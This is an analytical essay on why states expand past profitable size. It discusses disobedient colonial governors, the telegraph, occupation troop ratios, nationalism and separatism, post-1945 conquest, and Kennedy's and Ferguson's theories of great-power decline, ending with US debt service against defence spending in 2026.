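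Some leaders did refuse territory. Britain gave up the Transkei in southern Africa in 1835, partly because it seemed worthless and partly because the treatment of its people had caused revulsion at home. Anderson thinks leaders usually gave the most weight to the risk of war or economic isolation. Only 9% of the risky expansions in his data were inadvertent, compared with 32% of the others, but the difference is no longer statistically significant once he accounts for the number of cases in sub-Saharan Africa.

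These figures show that agents often bypassed the capital, but not how often they pushed a state past its equilibrium size. Anderson doesn't estimate what each territory cost and yielded, and some, such as Singapore, were probably good bargains. He also leaves out failed attempts because they are hard to find in the records. He suspects that the true count is higher than 55, because leaders had reason to hide episodes that made them look weak.

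### Choosing and paying governors

A ruler can try to prevent such behaviour by choosing loyal people and punishing disobedient ones. Anderson doubts that either worked well in large empires, which had too many remote posts to fill and often rewarded disobedience that succeeded. The evidence on more ordinary failings is better. Guo Xu's *The Costs of Patronage* (2018) uses personnel and public finance records to study the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966.

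Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies chose governors at his own discretion. This could have been an advantage, since a minister might know which of his acquaintances he could trust. In a 2017 draft covering 456 governors in 70 colonies, Xu counts a governor as connected if he shared ancestry, aristocratic rank or an elite school or university with the minister. Ministers lasted about three years and governors served six-year terms, so a governor could gain or lose a connection without changing jobs. Xu could therefore compare the same governor in the same post with and without a connection to the minister.

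In the draft's estimates, governors earned 10% more when they were connected because they got better-paid colonies, but they raised 4% less revenue in the same post. Connected governors also granted more customs exemptions and invested less. The pay and revenue gaps disappeared after 1930, when a reform placed appointments under an independent board.

The four percent figure compares favoured governors with others, who may also have done much that London disliked, so it does not estimate Williamson's control loss. Still, the result suggests that control loss depends partly on how a state appoints its officials, and that a state can reduce this loss without becoming smaller. Comparing the same governor with and without a connection is more convincing than comparing the periods before and after 1930, because the Depression and other changes also affected colonial finances.

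Queralt (2024) found something similar in 12 British colonies in Africa between 1929 and 1969. Imperial aid helped raise tax revenue there, partly because career officials who shared London's aims had replaced patronage governors. The damage from patronage may have outlasted the empire. Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, found that countries that had more patronage governors are less able to raise taxes today.

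Pay can also influence officials. A high salary, which economists call an efficiency wage, gives an official more to lose from dismissal. The alternative is to make someone the residual claimant, who keeps whatever is left after costs and so has a reason to manage well. Joshua Hill, in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, compared the two using governors' salaries from 1864 to 1911 and the spread of the telegraph. If London paid governors extra because it couldn't watch them, the telegraph should have reduced the premium. Hill concluded that Britain relied mainly on a form of residual claimancy.

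### Whether the telegraph tightened control

The British colonial secretary Michael Hicks Beach complained of his representative in southern Africa, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." Shortly afterwards, in 1879, the representative conquered Zululand. Anderson's figures support the complaint. Where the territory already had a telegraph station, 8% of expansions were inadvertent, compared with 38% where it had none. The difference is still 23 percentage points after controlling for the year, the distance from the capital, the risk and several other factors.

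This is good evidence that faster messages helped capitals control their agents, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Territories with a telegraph station probably differed in other ways from those without, and may have been harder for a few soldiers or traders to seize. The share of inadvertent cases would also fall if capitals ordered more conquests in places with a telegraph, even if agents there disobeyed as often as before.

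The telegraph did more to reduce delays than to stop governors from withholding information or pursuing their own aims. Ten of the 55 inadvertent expansions happened even though there was a telegraph station. A governor still decided what to report, and distant ministers often had no other source. He could also ignore his orders. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who commanded French forces in Algeria, advised officers to burn their instructions "so as to avoid the temptation of reading them".

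### Rosa's argument that cheaper information shrinks states

Williamson's model implies that better communication should make states larger if it reduces control loss. However, the French economist Jean-Jacques Rosa argues in *The Industry of States and the Society of Nations* that modern information technology has made them smaller.

Rosa treats a state as a firm that sells protection and other public services. Societies can coordinate people through hierarchies, in which a central authority gives orders, or through markets, in which people make their own arrangements. He thinks hierarchies do better when information is scarce and markets when it is abundant. Abundant information therefore reduces the best size of both firms and governments, and large states break up. Smaller states should also mean fewer wars, since he thinks wars between states come mainly from neighbours trying to expand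 at the same time.

He sees this pattern in the twentieth century, when power became concentrated in a few large states and then dispersed. The five largest economies produced 19% of world output in 1820, 47% in 1950 and 41% in 1992.

Rosa's argument is weakest where it assumes that cheaper information helps markets more than hierarchies. Suppose it costs 10 to coordinate some activity through a hierarchy and 12 through a market. If technology halves both costs, to 5 and 6, the hierarchy still costs less. The market would have to fall below 5 to replace it, and Rosa does not measure either cost. Which of the two benefits more may depend on the technology. A telegraph line from London to a governor helps the hierarchy, while a phone that shows a farmer prices in several towns helps the market.

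Shares of world output are also a poor measure of the best size of a state. The share of the United States, the largest economy, fell from 29% in 1950 to 22% in 1992 because other economies grew faster, not because the country broke up. The growing number of states is more relevant, but democracy and freer trade could also explain it. Rosa notes that population growth could produce more states even if their best size had not changed, but replies that states have also multiplied where the population was stable.

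Rosa's forecasts have had mixed results. In 2005 he thought the attempt to build a federal Europe around the euro was doomed. The European Union has not become a federal state, and Britain has left it, but the number of countries using the euro has grown from 12 to 21. He also expected conflicts to be limited to civil wars and wars of secession as long as hierarchies kept shrinking. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Rosa could answer that hierarchies had stopped shrinking by then, but he would need evidence other than the invasion itself.

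## Resistance by conquered populations

Conquered people may resist even a governor who follows every order from the capital. They can hide their harvests, go on strike, attack his officials or fight for independence. Resistance reduces what a province yields and forces the state to keep more troops there, so a conquest that looked profitable can start losing money once the war is over.

### How many troops an occupation needs

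*Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) compares the forces that governments have used to keep order. Quinlivan argued that the size of the force needed depends on the number of inhabitants rather than the number of guerrillas, because most of the soldiers and police guard towns and villages and cut the guerrillas off from their supporters, which they have to do wherever people live.

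| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants | Force for a country of 40 million at the same density |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | 2.2 | 88,000 |
| Ordinary policing in the United States | 2.3 | 92,000 |
| Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 228,000 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 264,000 |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 | 800,000 |
| Northern Ireland | 20 | 800,000 |

These figures show the forces that governments used, which may be more or less than they needed. Quinlivan calls the cases "suggestive rather than definitive". Britain kept about 32,000 soldiers and police in Northern Ireland, or 20 per 1,000 residents, for more than 25 years, so even that ratio did not bring a quick end to the violence.

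A country of 40 million people, roughly Ukraine's population before the 2022 invasion, would need 800,000 troops at the Malayan density. Soldiers need time at home to rest and retrain. If a fifth of an army is abroad at any time on six-month tours, each soldier has 24 months between tours. Keeping 800,000 in the field would then take an army of 4 million. With a third of the army abroad, 2.4 million would be enough, but the break would shrink to 12 months. Quinlivan concluded that many countries are too big for outsiders to stabilise.

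An occupier needs far fewer of its own soldiers if it can recruit local people. The security forces on the British side in Malaya totaled about 111,000, of whom some 71,000 were police and special constables, largely recruited in Malaya.

### Whether 20 per 1,000 is a threshold

Many people came to treat 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants as the standard for a successful occupation. McGrath's *Troop Density* examined seven military operations and found that the figure rested on questionable assumptions. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman later tested it on 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War. Denser forces did somewhat better on average, but no threshold, including 20 per 1,000, reliably separated success from failure.

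Another statistical estimate also finds that the chance of success rises gradually, from 50% with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants to 75% with 40. In the country of 40 million, that means 640,000 troops for a 50% chance and 1.6 million for a 75% chance. A ruler might well decide that the additional 960,000 troops cost more than the province is worth, since they raise the chance of success by only 25 percentage points.

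The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies military history, compared troops with insurgents instead of inhabitants in 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War. Governments with more than ten troops per insurgent nearly always won. This seems to contradict Richard Clutterbuck's 1966 book on Malaya, which called such ratios "a dangerous illusion". But a government can reach ten to one either by sending more troops or because few people join the rebels. If it is often because few people join, the ratio mostly measures how unpopular the insurgency was, and a planner can't count on the same result from sending more soldiers.

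### Why holding territory became more expensive

Quinlivan's explanation is mainly demographic. Before the Second World War, a small landing force of American marines and sailors could often secure a Caribbean port. By 1993 Havana had 2.2 million people and Santo Domingo 1.3 million. Holding a city of one million with a force of more than 10 per 1,000 residents could tie up about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions.

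A growing population is harder for an army of fixed size to hold, but it also includes more taxpayers. The cost per inhabitant rises only if the occupier needs more troops per thousand people or if each soldier becomes more expensive.

Whether an occupier can afford a given density of troops depends on what each soldier costs, and soldiers from rich countries are very expensive. Suppose each one costs 100,000 a year, including equipment and transport, and the average income in the occupied country is 5,000. With 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, the occupation costs 2,000 per inhabitant, so the occupier would have to take 40% of the population's income to break even. If it could hire local forces for 10,000 each, the cost would fall to 200 per inhabitant, or 4% of income.

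Nationalism probably raised the number of troops needed, because it gave people a reason to object to foreign rule even where the foreigners governed them no worse than their own princes had. The average territory of a state grew for centuries, then began to shrink toward the end of the nineteenth century. *Nationalism and the puzzle of reversing state size* (Cederman, Girardin and Muller-Crepon, 2023) argues that nationalism is the main reason states have become smaller. The shrinkage is hard to explain with the sociologist Charles Tilly's theory, which attributes the growth of European states to the demands of war.

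One study used maps of state borders and ethnic settlement over time to test two predictions about departures from the ideal of one state for each nation. The first was that states containing several ethnic groups would lose territory. The second was that states whose dominant group also lived across the border would expand. It tested them on the state system as a whole, on individual states and on pairs of states. Nationalism had both effects, but the losses outweighed the gains.

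In a book chapter, Cederman, Girardin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways nationalism moves borders. Unification enlarged states in the nineteenth century, as in Germany and Italy, but secession, which shrinks states, had a larger effect. Irredentism, in which a state takes part of a neighbouring state where its own ethnic group lives, had no effect on average state size.

The result for irredentism follows almost from arithmetic alone. Three states of 100 units each have an average size of 100. If two of them unite, the average rises to 150, and if one splits instead, it falls to 75. If one takes 20 units from another, the average stays at 100. For the same reason, the average is a poor measure of how much land large states have lost. The independence of a small island lowers it about as much as the independence of a subcontinent. The tests on individual states are more informative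 because they can show whether it was the diverse states that shrank.

Governments influence the ethnic map, which complicates even these tests. A state that taught its minorities the national language a century ago now looks more homogeneous than one that failed to. Diversity may therefore partly reflect a weak government, which would be more likely to lose territory anyway. A secession also does not prove that holding the region had become too expensive, since freer trade and democracy could have made independence more attractive.

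### Railways and separatism

Better transport helps a government reach a restless province, but also helps people there reach one another. Political scientists have compared these two effects in Europe outside the British Isles, using maps of railways built between 1834 and 1922.

They took the settlement areas of ethnic groups from 73 historical maps and divided them at state borders, so that Poles in Russia and Poles in Austria counted separately. For each year from 1816 to 1945, they recorded whether a minority first claimed autonomy or independence, began a secessionist civil war, or seceded. They then compared the change after a group's first railway arrived with the change over the same years among groups that had none.

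In an average year, there were 1.12 separatist events for every 100 minority groups. The first railway raised this rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the simplest estimate, and by more than 2 points in an estimate that allows the effect to change over time. The increase began soon after the railway opened, lasted for decades, and seems to have faded after about 50 years. There is no sign that railways eventually made separatism less likely than before.

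Governments sometimes built railways where they expected trouble, which could make railways appear to cause separatism. A new line from St Petersburg to Warsaw, for example, allowed the tsar to send troops against the Polish revolt of 1863. The researchers therefore simulated the network that each state would have built if it had used the same length of track to connect as many people as possible. The simulated routes did not depend on unrest, and when the researchers used them to predict the real ones, they again found that railways increased separatism.

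The effect depended on which places a railway connected. Shortening the journey between a minority region and the capital by one standard deviation reduced the yearly risk by 0.79 percentage points, while shortening journeys within the region by one standard deviation increased it by 0.34 points. Better access to large cities made little difference. These estimates are less secure than the main result because they depend more on the assumption that nothing else changed at the same time. But they help explain why the first railway in a minority region tended to cause trouble. It always improved travel within the region, while the journey to the capital also depended on lines elsewhere.

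Railways increased separatism most among large minorities and in poor states that raised little tax, mainly the Russian and Ottoman empires and their successors. The increase was mostly in political claims and civil wars, and the evidence that railways led to more successful secessions is much weaker. Railways therefore seem to have made minorities harder to control, usually without leading to their independence.

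A state that uses faster communications to supervise its governors may therefore have to spend part of what it saves on policing the governed.

### How states have lowered resistance

Mylonas's *Nation-Building* describes government policies toward minorities that range from assimilation to exclusion. France is the usual example of successful assimilation. Railways, schools and military service turned people who spoke regional languages into French citizens, but this took about a century after the Revolution. Schooling and conscription mainly affect the young, so a government pays for them decades before it gets the full benefit, while people who object to the new schools can resist as soon as they open.

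Citizenship can also make conquered people want to stay in an empire, as it may have done in Rome. According to Spolaore, political rights for minorities make disagreement less damaging in modern states, but consensus is harder to reach in societies with a history of civil war. Conquerors face the same difficulty, since they have usually just fought the people whose consent they need.

Under **indirect rule**, the state leaves local leaders in charge and takes only part of the revenue. Suppose the fourth imaginary province yields 45 and would cost 65 to hold without a local prince. If a prince governs it and keeps 20 of the revenue, the state receives 25. If his authority also keeps the province calm enough to hold with a garrison costing 15, the state gains 10 a year, and its equilibrium size increases from three provinces to four.

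Under this arrangement, the prince keeps followers whom he could lead in a revolt and revenue that the state may later want. In the nineteenth century, many European governments replaced local intermediaries with their own officials, which gave the old elites a reason to organise resistance. Serbs resisted the Ottoman Empire's Tanzimat reforms, which centralised government.

Indirect rule can also leave problems for later governments. Ethnic war after independence was more likely where colonial powers had ruled only some groups indirectly, or had given groups unequal representation in the legislature and the security forces. A coloniser that expected to be gone by then had little reason to consider this risk.

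Terror can also reduce resistance. Liberman found that ruthless occupiers extracted wealth from industrial societies, which suggests that terror can be profitable. In Quinlivan's figures, India fought Sikh militants in Punjab with less than a third as many soldiers and police per inhabitant as Britain used in Malaya. Human rights organisations denounced the campaign for hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Brutality may partly explain the low ratio, but the militants may also have had less support than rebels elsewhere. Even this campaign took about 115,000 soldiers and police, so terror did not remove the need for personnel.

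### Conquest since 1945

If populations became harder to hold, conquerors should have turned to places with few people. The political scientist Dan Altman found such a shift in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020). Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war, a strategy known as the *fait accompli*. They have increasingly chosen areas with a small population and no garrison. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought.

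The change is large when measured by the number of people affected rather than the number of attempts. The Economist reports that conquest brought perhaps 1% of the world's population under new rulers in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. It also reports that, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas, violent bids for territory in Altman's data have fallen from about one a year to almost none.

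Resistance is only one possible explanation. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, credits an international norm against taking territory by force. Altman disagrees, because seizing a small, empty area violates the norm too, and such seizures have not become less common. He thinks states are avoiding war with the country that owns the land. A defender of Fazal's explanation could reply that other countries enforce the norm only when the violation is large, which would produce the same pattern.

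Altman's data do not show how much the fear of resistance matters. Conquerors may choose empty islands because there are no inhabitants to rebel, or because the owner may not think the island worth a war. Looking at attempts to seize populated areas that have no garrison would help to distinguish the two explanations. If conquerors avoid these areas as well, they probably fear the inhabitants more than the defending army.

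Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that neither the land's material worth nor the ethnicity of its people can account for most attempts at small seizures of territory since 1945. States more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, often because of the career incentives of military officers. An officer who wants a promotion may therefore gain even if the state gets nothing from the land, much as colonial agents once benefited from conquests that their governments had not ordered.

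Russia's attempt to take the whole of Ukraine in 2022 was very different from these small seizures. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier but warns that the norm against conquest is crumbling. If Russia keeps Ukrainian territory, and especially if other countries recognise the transfer, more states may be tempted to try the same.

More recent evidence only partly supports the idea that conquest is returning. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's announcement of his book *Taking Territory*, Altman now has data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. He still finds that large conquests have become less common while small, targeted seizures have persisted. Ukraine is a very serious exception to the decline in large conquests, but one war does not show that the trend has reversed.

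Nationalism could lead to more attempts at conquest even though it makes conquered people harder to rule. *The Future Is History*, by Cederman, Pengl and colleagues, studies how memories of past "golden ages" affected territorial claims and conflict in Europe after Napoleon, and cites the invasion of Ukraine as a modern example of such revisionism. A government that wants to restore a lost empire may value a province far above the taxes it could collect there. International recognition would make such a conquest even more rewarding, but it would not reduce the number of troops needed to hold people who continued to resist.

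## Why great powers pass the limit, and whether that makes them decline

Large states have often kept provinces, bases and allies that cost more than they brought in. Some of these commitments came from governors who conquered without orders, and others from bad information. But governments have also deliberately expanded past the point of profit, with plenty of support at home.

### Who gains from a losing conquest

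The coalitions that Snyder blames for overexpansion meet little opposition because each taxpayer loses little from any one conquest, while a general, a colonial trading company or a shipbuilder can gain a great deal.

Suppose three such groups each want a province that would bring the group 30 a year and cost the treasury 45. Each group pays a tenth of all taxes, and none is strong enough to get its way alone. If the three support one another, the state takes all three provinces at a cost of 135 a year. Each group pays 13.5 of this and gains 30. Everyone else pays the remaining 94.5 and gains nothing, so the country loses 45 a year overall. Political scientists call this bargain logrolling. None of the groups wanted an empire this large, since each would have preferred to get its own province without paying for the other two.

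The groups also have to persuade the public. According to Snyder, they use "myths of empire", such as the belief that the loss of one outpost will lead to the loss of the rest, or that a show of force makes rivals back down instead of uniting. Leaders who repeat these claims for long enough may come to believe them. Snyder expects the worst overexpansion where a few groups with narrow interests share power, as in Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1930s. Voters, or a single strong leadership, have more reason to consider the full burden of expansion.

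In an autocracy, most of the people who pay for a war have no vote. The historian Niall Ferguson argues in a chapter called *Understretch* that war can then be rational for the rulers if they receive the gains quickly. Nazi Germany's income from occupied territory rose from 3% of its national product to 16% in 1943. The war cost far more than that, but Hermann Göring and other leading Nazis made fortunes from plunder.

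Some wars paid for themselves, which may have made later ones look more attractive. After its defeat in 1871, France had to pay Germany 5 billion francs, four times the Prussian defence budget of the year before. Japan's indemnity from China in 1895 was about double what the war had cost. But the roughly $1.4 billion that Germany demanded from Russia in 1918 was only 7% of what Germany had spent on the First World War.

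A state can also refuse to withdraw because it fears for its reputation. In the imaginary state with five provinces, the first three bring in a surplus of 120 a year and the fourth loses 20. Suppose giving up the fourth would encourage revolts and create a 10% chance of losing the first three. The expected loss is 12 a year, so the state should still withdraw. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 24, and keeping the fourth province loses less.

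This reasoning can be sound, but nobody can observe the probability, and the argument works just as well for a worthless province as for a valuable one. Honour is even harder to value. The fighting in the Netherlands, which the Habsburgs continued partly for honour, cost Spain far more than its American conquests brought in.

### From overstretch to decline

Gilpin and Kennedy describe much the same path from expansion to decline:

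1. A rising state takes on territory, allies and bases while it can easily afford them. Kennedy reasons that wealth supports military power, which in turn helps to acquire and protect wealth.
2. Rivals copy its best techniques, as Gilpin argued in 1981, and some of them grow faster. In his 1988 article, Gilpin follows Thucydides in treating this uneven growth as the driving force of international relations.
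3. Protection takes a larger share of the leading state's output, partly because of the rising military costs that Gilpin describes. Kennedy thinks that great powers in relative decline "instinctively" spend more on security.
4. Investment falls. Kennedy blames military spending, and Gilpin blames consumption as well.
5. With less investment the economy grows more slowly, so the state loses more of its relative power and finds its old commitments even harder to protect.

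A state can go through the second step without reaching the fourth. To see how much each step contributes, suppose a leading state produces twice as much as its rival, which grows at 4% a year. The leader spends 5% of its output on defence, invests 20% and grows at 2%. Suppose also that each percentage point of output moved from investment to defence reduces the leader's growth by 0.1 points.

| Defence, share of output | Investment, share of output | Leader's growth per year | Years until the rival catches up |
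|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 2.5% | 48 |
| 5% | 20% | 2.0% | 36 |
| 8% | 17% | 1.7% | 31 |
| 15% | 10% | 1.0% | 24 |

If the leader raises defence spending from 5% to 8%, the rival catches up about five years sooner. But the rival catches up in every row, even when the leader has no armed forces. Most of the relative decline in this example comes from the rival's faster growth, and overstretch only speeds up the decline.

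The table is also based on the assumption that every extra soldier reduces investment. If the government pays for him by taxing consumption instead, growth need not slow. Kennedy thought the United States was making the more damaging choice in the 1980s, because it put so much of its research into weapons while Germany and Japan concentrated on civilian products.

A hegemon can lose its lead, and go to war over it, without overstretching, as in the oldest case in this literature. In Gilpin's account of Thucydides, Sparta led the Greeks against Persia and then retreated into isolation, with little interest in trade or an overseas empire. It fell behind because Athens grew through commerce, sea power and the subject cities it acquired after the Persian war. Sparta's fear of that growth led to war.

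### How Kennedy's forecasts turned out

Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) included forecasts that can now be checked against almost forty years of evidence. In Reason's *Past Our Prime?*, Steven Hayward quotes Kennedy's warning that American obligations had become "far larger than the country's power to defend them all simultaneously". Kennedy said the United States could not preserve its existing position.

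| Power | Kennedy's forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Relative decline | Broke up in 1991, and Russia's economy continued to decline |
| United States | Relative decline | Growth of 3.6% a year from 1992 to 1999, with budget surpluses by the end |
| Western Europe | Relative decline unless it united | A single market and a common currency |
| Japan | Rise | A slump that began in the early 1990s and lasted at least a decade |
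| China | Rise | A slowdown around 2000, then the largest share of world output |

Nau (2001), in *Why 'The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers' was wrong*, judged that only Kennedy's forecast about the Soviet Union had held up, and not for the reasons Kennedy gave. Kennedy declined to reply and suggested waiting another decade or so. Waiting was good advice in the case of China, which Nau thought had stalled. Inkstick's *What Will the World After America as We Know It Look Like* cites IMF estimates that China produces 20% of world output in 2026, the United States 15% and the European Union 14%, adjusted for price differences.

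The forecasts therefore look better now than they did in 2001, but they are still a poor test of whether military commitments cause decline. Inkstick attributes America's falling share mainly to faster growth in other countries. This is the second step of the sequence, and it could happen to a state with no commitments abroad.

Nau thinks that Kennedy neglected domestic reform. He credits American growth, which averaged 4.3% a year from 1983 to 1989, to lower inflation, deregulation and better incentives, and notes that military spending was high at the time. But the period began just after a serious recession, when fast growth is common. The evidence from the 1990s is just as ambiguous. Ferguson observes in *Understretch* that Western governments apparently followed Kennedy's advice. By 1997 American defence spending had fallen to 3.4% of output and growth had picked up, so Kennedy's forecast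 of decline may have failed because the government heeded it.

The Soviet Union seems to be Kennedy's best case, and Nau partly concedes it when he writes that American military spending bankrupted the Soviet state. But he also argues that the military balance changed little after 1970. On his account, the decisive change was that Soviet citizens stopped accepting their government's right to use force, and refused to take up arms for it in 1991. He adds that Russia kept declining after giving up its empire and its war in Afghanistan. If their cost had been the main problem, giving them up should have brought some relief, though the collapse of the planned economy may have hidden it.

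Kennedy's argument fails more clearly for Japan, which had few military commitments and concentrated on civilian research, but whose economy stalled anyway. In 1982 the economist Mancur Olson had offered an internal explanation of decline, in which cartels and lobbies build up in a stable country and gradually weaken its economy. He argued that Germany and Japan did well after 1945 because dictatorship and defeat had destroyed these groups. Japan's later slump would fit his theory if new lobbies had formed by then, but the theory needs a measure of their strength that doesn't depend on how well the economy is doing.

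### Debt service and defence

Ferguson (2025) has since proposed a more precise warning sign in *Ferguson's Law*, claiming that any great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence risks ceasing to be one. The idea goes back to Adam Ferguson, a Scottish philosopher who warned in 1767 that borrowing could disguise the risks a state was running.

A government with large debts tends to cut its armed forces, because defaulting would make its next loan more expensive and cutting pensions or public services is unpopular. Rivals notice the cuts and may challenge it. Ferguson calls the point where a state starts spending more on debt service than on defence the "Ferguson limit".

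| Power | Debt service above defence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1575–1583 | Lost Portugal in 1640 and recognised Dutch independence in 1648 |
| Dutch Republic | 1714–1729 | Withdrew from great-power rivalry |
| France | By 1780 | Revolution in 1789 |
| Ottoman Empire | 1872, 1874, 1875 and some later years | Defaulted in 1875, and creditors controlled important taxes from 1881 |
| Austria-Hungary | Most years from 1867 to 1912 | Collapsed in 1918 |
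| Britain | 1920–1937 | Failed to deter Germany, then won the war |

The Ottoman case fits the theory best. Debt service was 2.7 times military spending in 1875, and because of the default later that year, the government lost control over its customs duties and tobacco taxes. In 1906 a budget crisis left soldiers unpaid for months, and about 17 mutinies had followed by 1908.

Other cases are much weaker. Spain passed the limit for only about eight years, and military spending averaged 75% of its outlays between 1556 and 1659. Spain was therefore usually well inside the limit during the century when it lost Portugal and the Dutch provinces.

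Britain is the most important exception, because it was over the limit for long periods while its power grew. By one set of estimates, debt service took 42% of government spending in 1739 and the army and navy took 39%. By 1792 the figures were 55% and 37%. Another set puts Britain over the limit only in 1790. Ferguson also reports that debt service took more than half of spending for almost all of 1818 to 1854. Defence must then have taken less than half, so Britain was over the limit for more than three decades while it was becoming the leading world power.

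His explanation for the eighteenth century is that Britain could borrow at an interest rate nearly two and a half percentage points lower than France's. If Britain paid 4% and France 6.4%, the same interest bill would support 60% more debt in Britain. This is convincing, but it implies that lenders' trust in the government matters more than the ratio of debt service to defence spending.

The United States was over the limit from 1790 to 1809 and again in the 1920s, and later became a superpower. It was also briefly over the limit in early 1998, at the height of its dominance. Great powers have also declined while inside the limit. All of them were inside it in 1913, and Germany's debt service was only about a tenth of its military budget. Within a decade, the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires had all fallen. Britain stayed inside the limit from 1937 to 1996 and lost nearly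 all of its empire in that time. Ferguson replies that Britain remained a great power until it crossed the limit again in 2010. But if British power ended with the Suez crisis of 1956, it ended while Britain was inside the limit, which counts against his argument.

### Which way the causation runs

A state can cross the limit because it is already in trouble. Payments on Spain's long-term bonds rose from 52% of Castilian revenue in 1667 to 87% in 1687, but revenue fell by 46% between 1679 and 1687. If revenue had been steady until 1679, the payments themselves fell slightly, from 52% to 47% of 1667 revenue, and the loss of revenue explains the entire increase in their share. By then Spain had already lost its wars against the Dutch and the French.

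War can cause both the debt and the decline. The First World War multiplied Britain's national debt by twelve, but it would have weakened the country even if the government had paid for it without borrowing.

Peace can also push a state over the limit. Suppose a government spends 40 on debt interest and 50 on defence. It crosses the limit if its interest bill rises to 51, which is a serious strain, but also if a rival collapses and it cuts defence to 39, which leaves it better off. The Dutch crossed the limit during a period of peace between two major wars, and Britain did so in 1920 after demobilising.

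Ferguson acknowledges that the limit is an indicator that cannot identify the causes of decline, and that a state can recover from crossing it. He also chose his cases partly because they carried heavy debts for a long time, which leaves out powers that declined with little debt. A fairer test would compare states with similar armies, rivals and growth rates, some over the limit and some not, and see which declined more.

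Another difficulty is that his definition counts repayments of the original loan as well as interest, so a government that repays a large loan early could cross the limit by reducing its debt. His figures for the United States, however, include only interest.

### Whether declining powers cut back

In Kennedy's sequence, a state in decline makes things worse by spending more on security. To check how often this happens, the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost its place in the ranking of the largest economies (*Graceful Decline?*, 2011). The declining power reduced its commitments in at least 11 and perhaps as many as 15 of them. Six of those 15 later regained their rank, while none of the other three did.

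This is good evidence that great powers usually respond to decline, which also suggests that Snyder's overexpanding states were not typical. It is much weaker evidence that cutting back helps them recover. Even if cutting back made no difference, there would be about a one in four chance that none of the three states that refused to do it would recover. States that can give up commitments peacefully may also have more reliable allies or less dangerous rivals, which could itself help them recover.

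Britain tried retrenchment twice in the twentieth century, with different results. In the 1920s it abandoned its policy of matching the next two largest navies combined, and accepted limits on its warships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Military spending stayed at or below 3% of GDP from 1922 until 1936. Ministers feared that rearming would endanger the recovery from the Depression and weaken British credit in a long war. But Germany used the same time to rearm, and by 1939 Britain had failed to deter Hitler and had to spend 9.2% of GDP on defence.

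After 1945 Britain gave up most of its colonies, beginning with India and Palestine. Ferguson thinks it probably gained military strength as it stopped having to police them. Britain also controlled interest rates and let inflation reduce the real value of its war debt, and suffered repeated currency crises as a result. Cutting commitments, as Britain did after 1945, brings a state closer to its equilibrium size, whereas cutting forces while keeping the empire, as it did in the 1920s, does not.

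### The United States in 2026

The United States passed Ferguson's limit in 2024, when net interest, at 3.1% of GDP, exceeded defence spending, at 3.0%. The gap between the two appears to have widened since. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2026, the government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Total debt is now above $40 trillion.

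The size of the interest bill depends on how it is measured. BNN Bloomberg gives $1.36 trillion for all debt service, which includes interest that one part of the government pays to another. *U.S. budget deficit swells to almost $2 trillion for fiscal 2026* (Harring, 2026) reports that net interest, the better measure of what the government pays to outsiders, was just over $1 trillion, up from $970 billion the year before. Interest exceeded defence spending over the year, according to a statement from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026). In July, net interest was $104 billion and defence spending was $91 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

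The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, expects the gap to grow. In its February projection, net interest rises from 3.3% of GDP in 2026 to 4.6% in 2036, when it would be almost double defence spending (House Budget Committee, 2026). Debt held by the public would rise from 101% of GDP to 120% over the same period (American Action Forum, *Highlights of CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*, 2026).

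These are signs of a serious debt problem, but not necessarily of imperial overstretch. From the Cuban missile crisis to the fall of the Berlin Wall, the United States spent an average of 6.4% of GDP on defence and 1.8% on interest, or 8.2% in total. In 2024 the total was 6.1%. The country crossed the limit mainly because the share of GDP it spends on defence has fallen by more than half.

Military commitments are not the main cause of the deficit either. Social Security cost nearly $1.7 trillion in fiscal 2026 and Medicare almost $1.1 trillion. If the government had spent nothing on defence, about half the deficit would have remained. Hayward objected similarly in 1988 that Kennedy worried about the economic burden of defence but said nothing about welfare spending, which was much larger.

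The United States could even return inside the limit by borrowing more, although this would make its debt problem worse. In its budget for fiscal 2027, the U.S. Government requested $1.5 trillion for defence, an increase of 44%. If Congress approved the request and the armed forces spent all the money in one year, defence spending would exceed interest payments again. Borrowing the extra $460 billion or so at 5% would add about $23 billion a year to the interest bill.

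Ferguson thinks that without radical reform of programmes such as Social Security, only a "productivity miracle" can bring the country back inside the limit, and he mentions artificial intelligence as a possible source. Real growth would have to be roughly 4.8% a year just to keep the debt from rising as a share of GDP. Lawder (2026) reports in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* that the deficit was 6.2% of GDP in fiscal 2026. Net interest was 3.3% of GDP, so the government spent 2.9% of GDP more than it raised even before interest. With debt at about 100% of GDP, growth must exceed the interest rate by 2.9 percentage points to offset that gap, and the CBO expected a real interest rate of 1.9% in 2026. Faster growth would also help by raising tax revenue, but it might push up interest rates.

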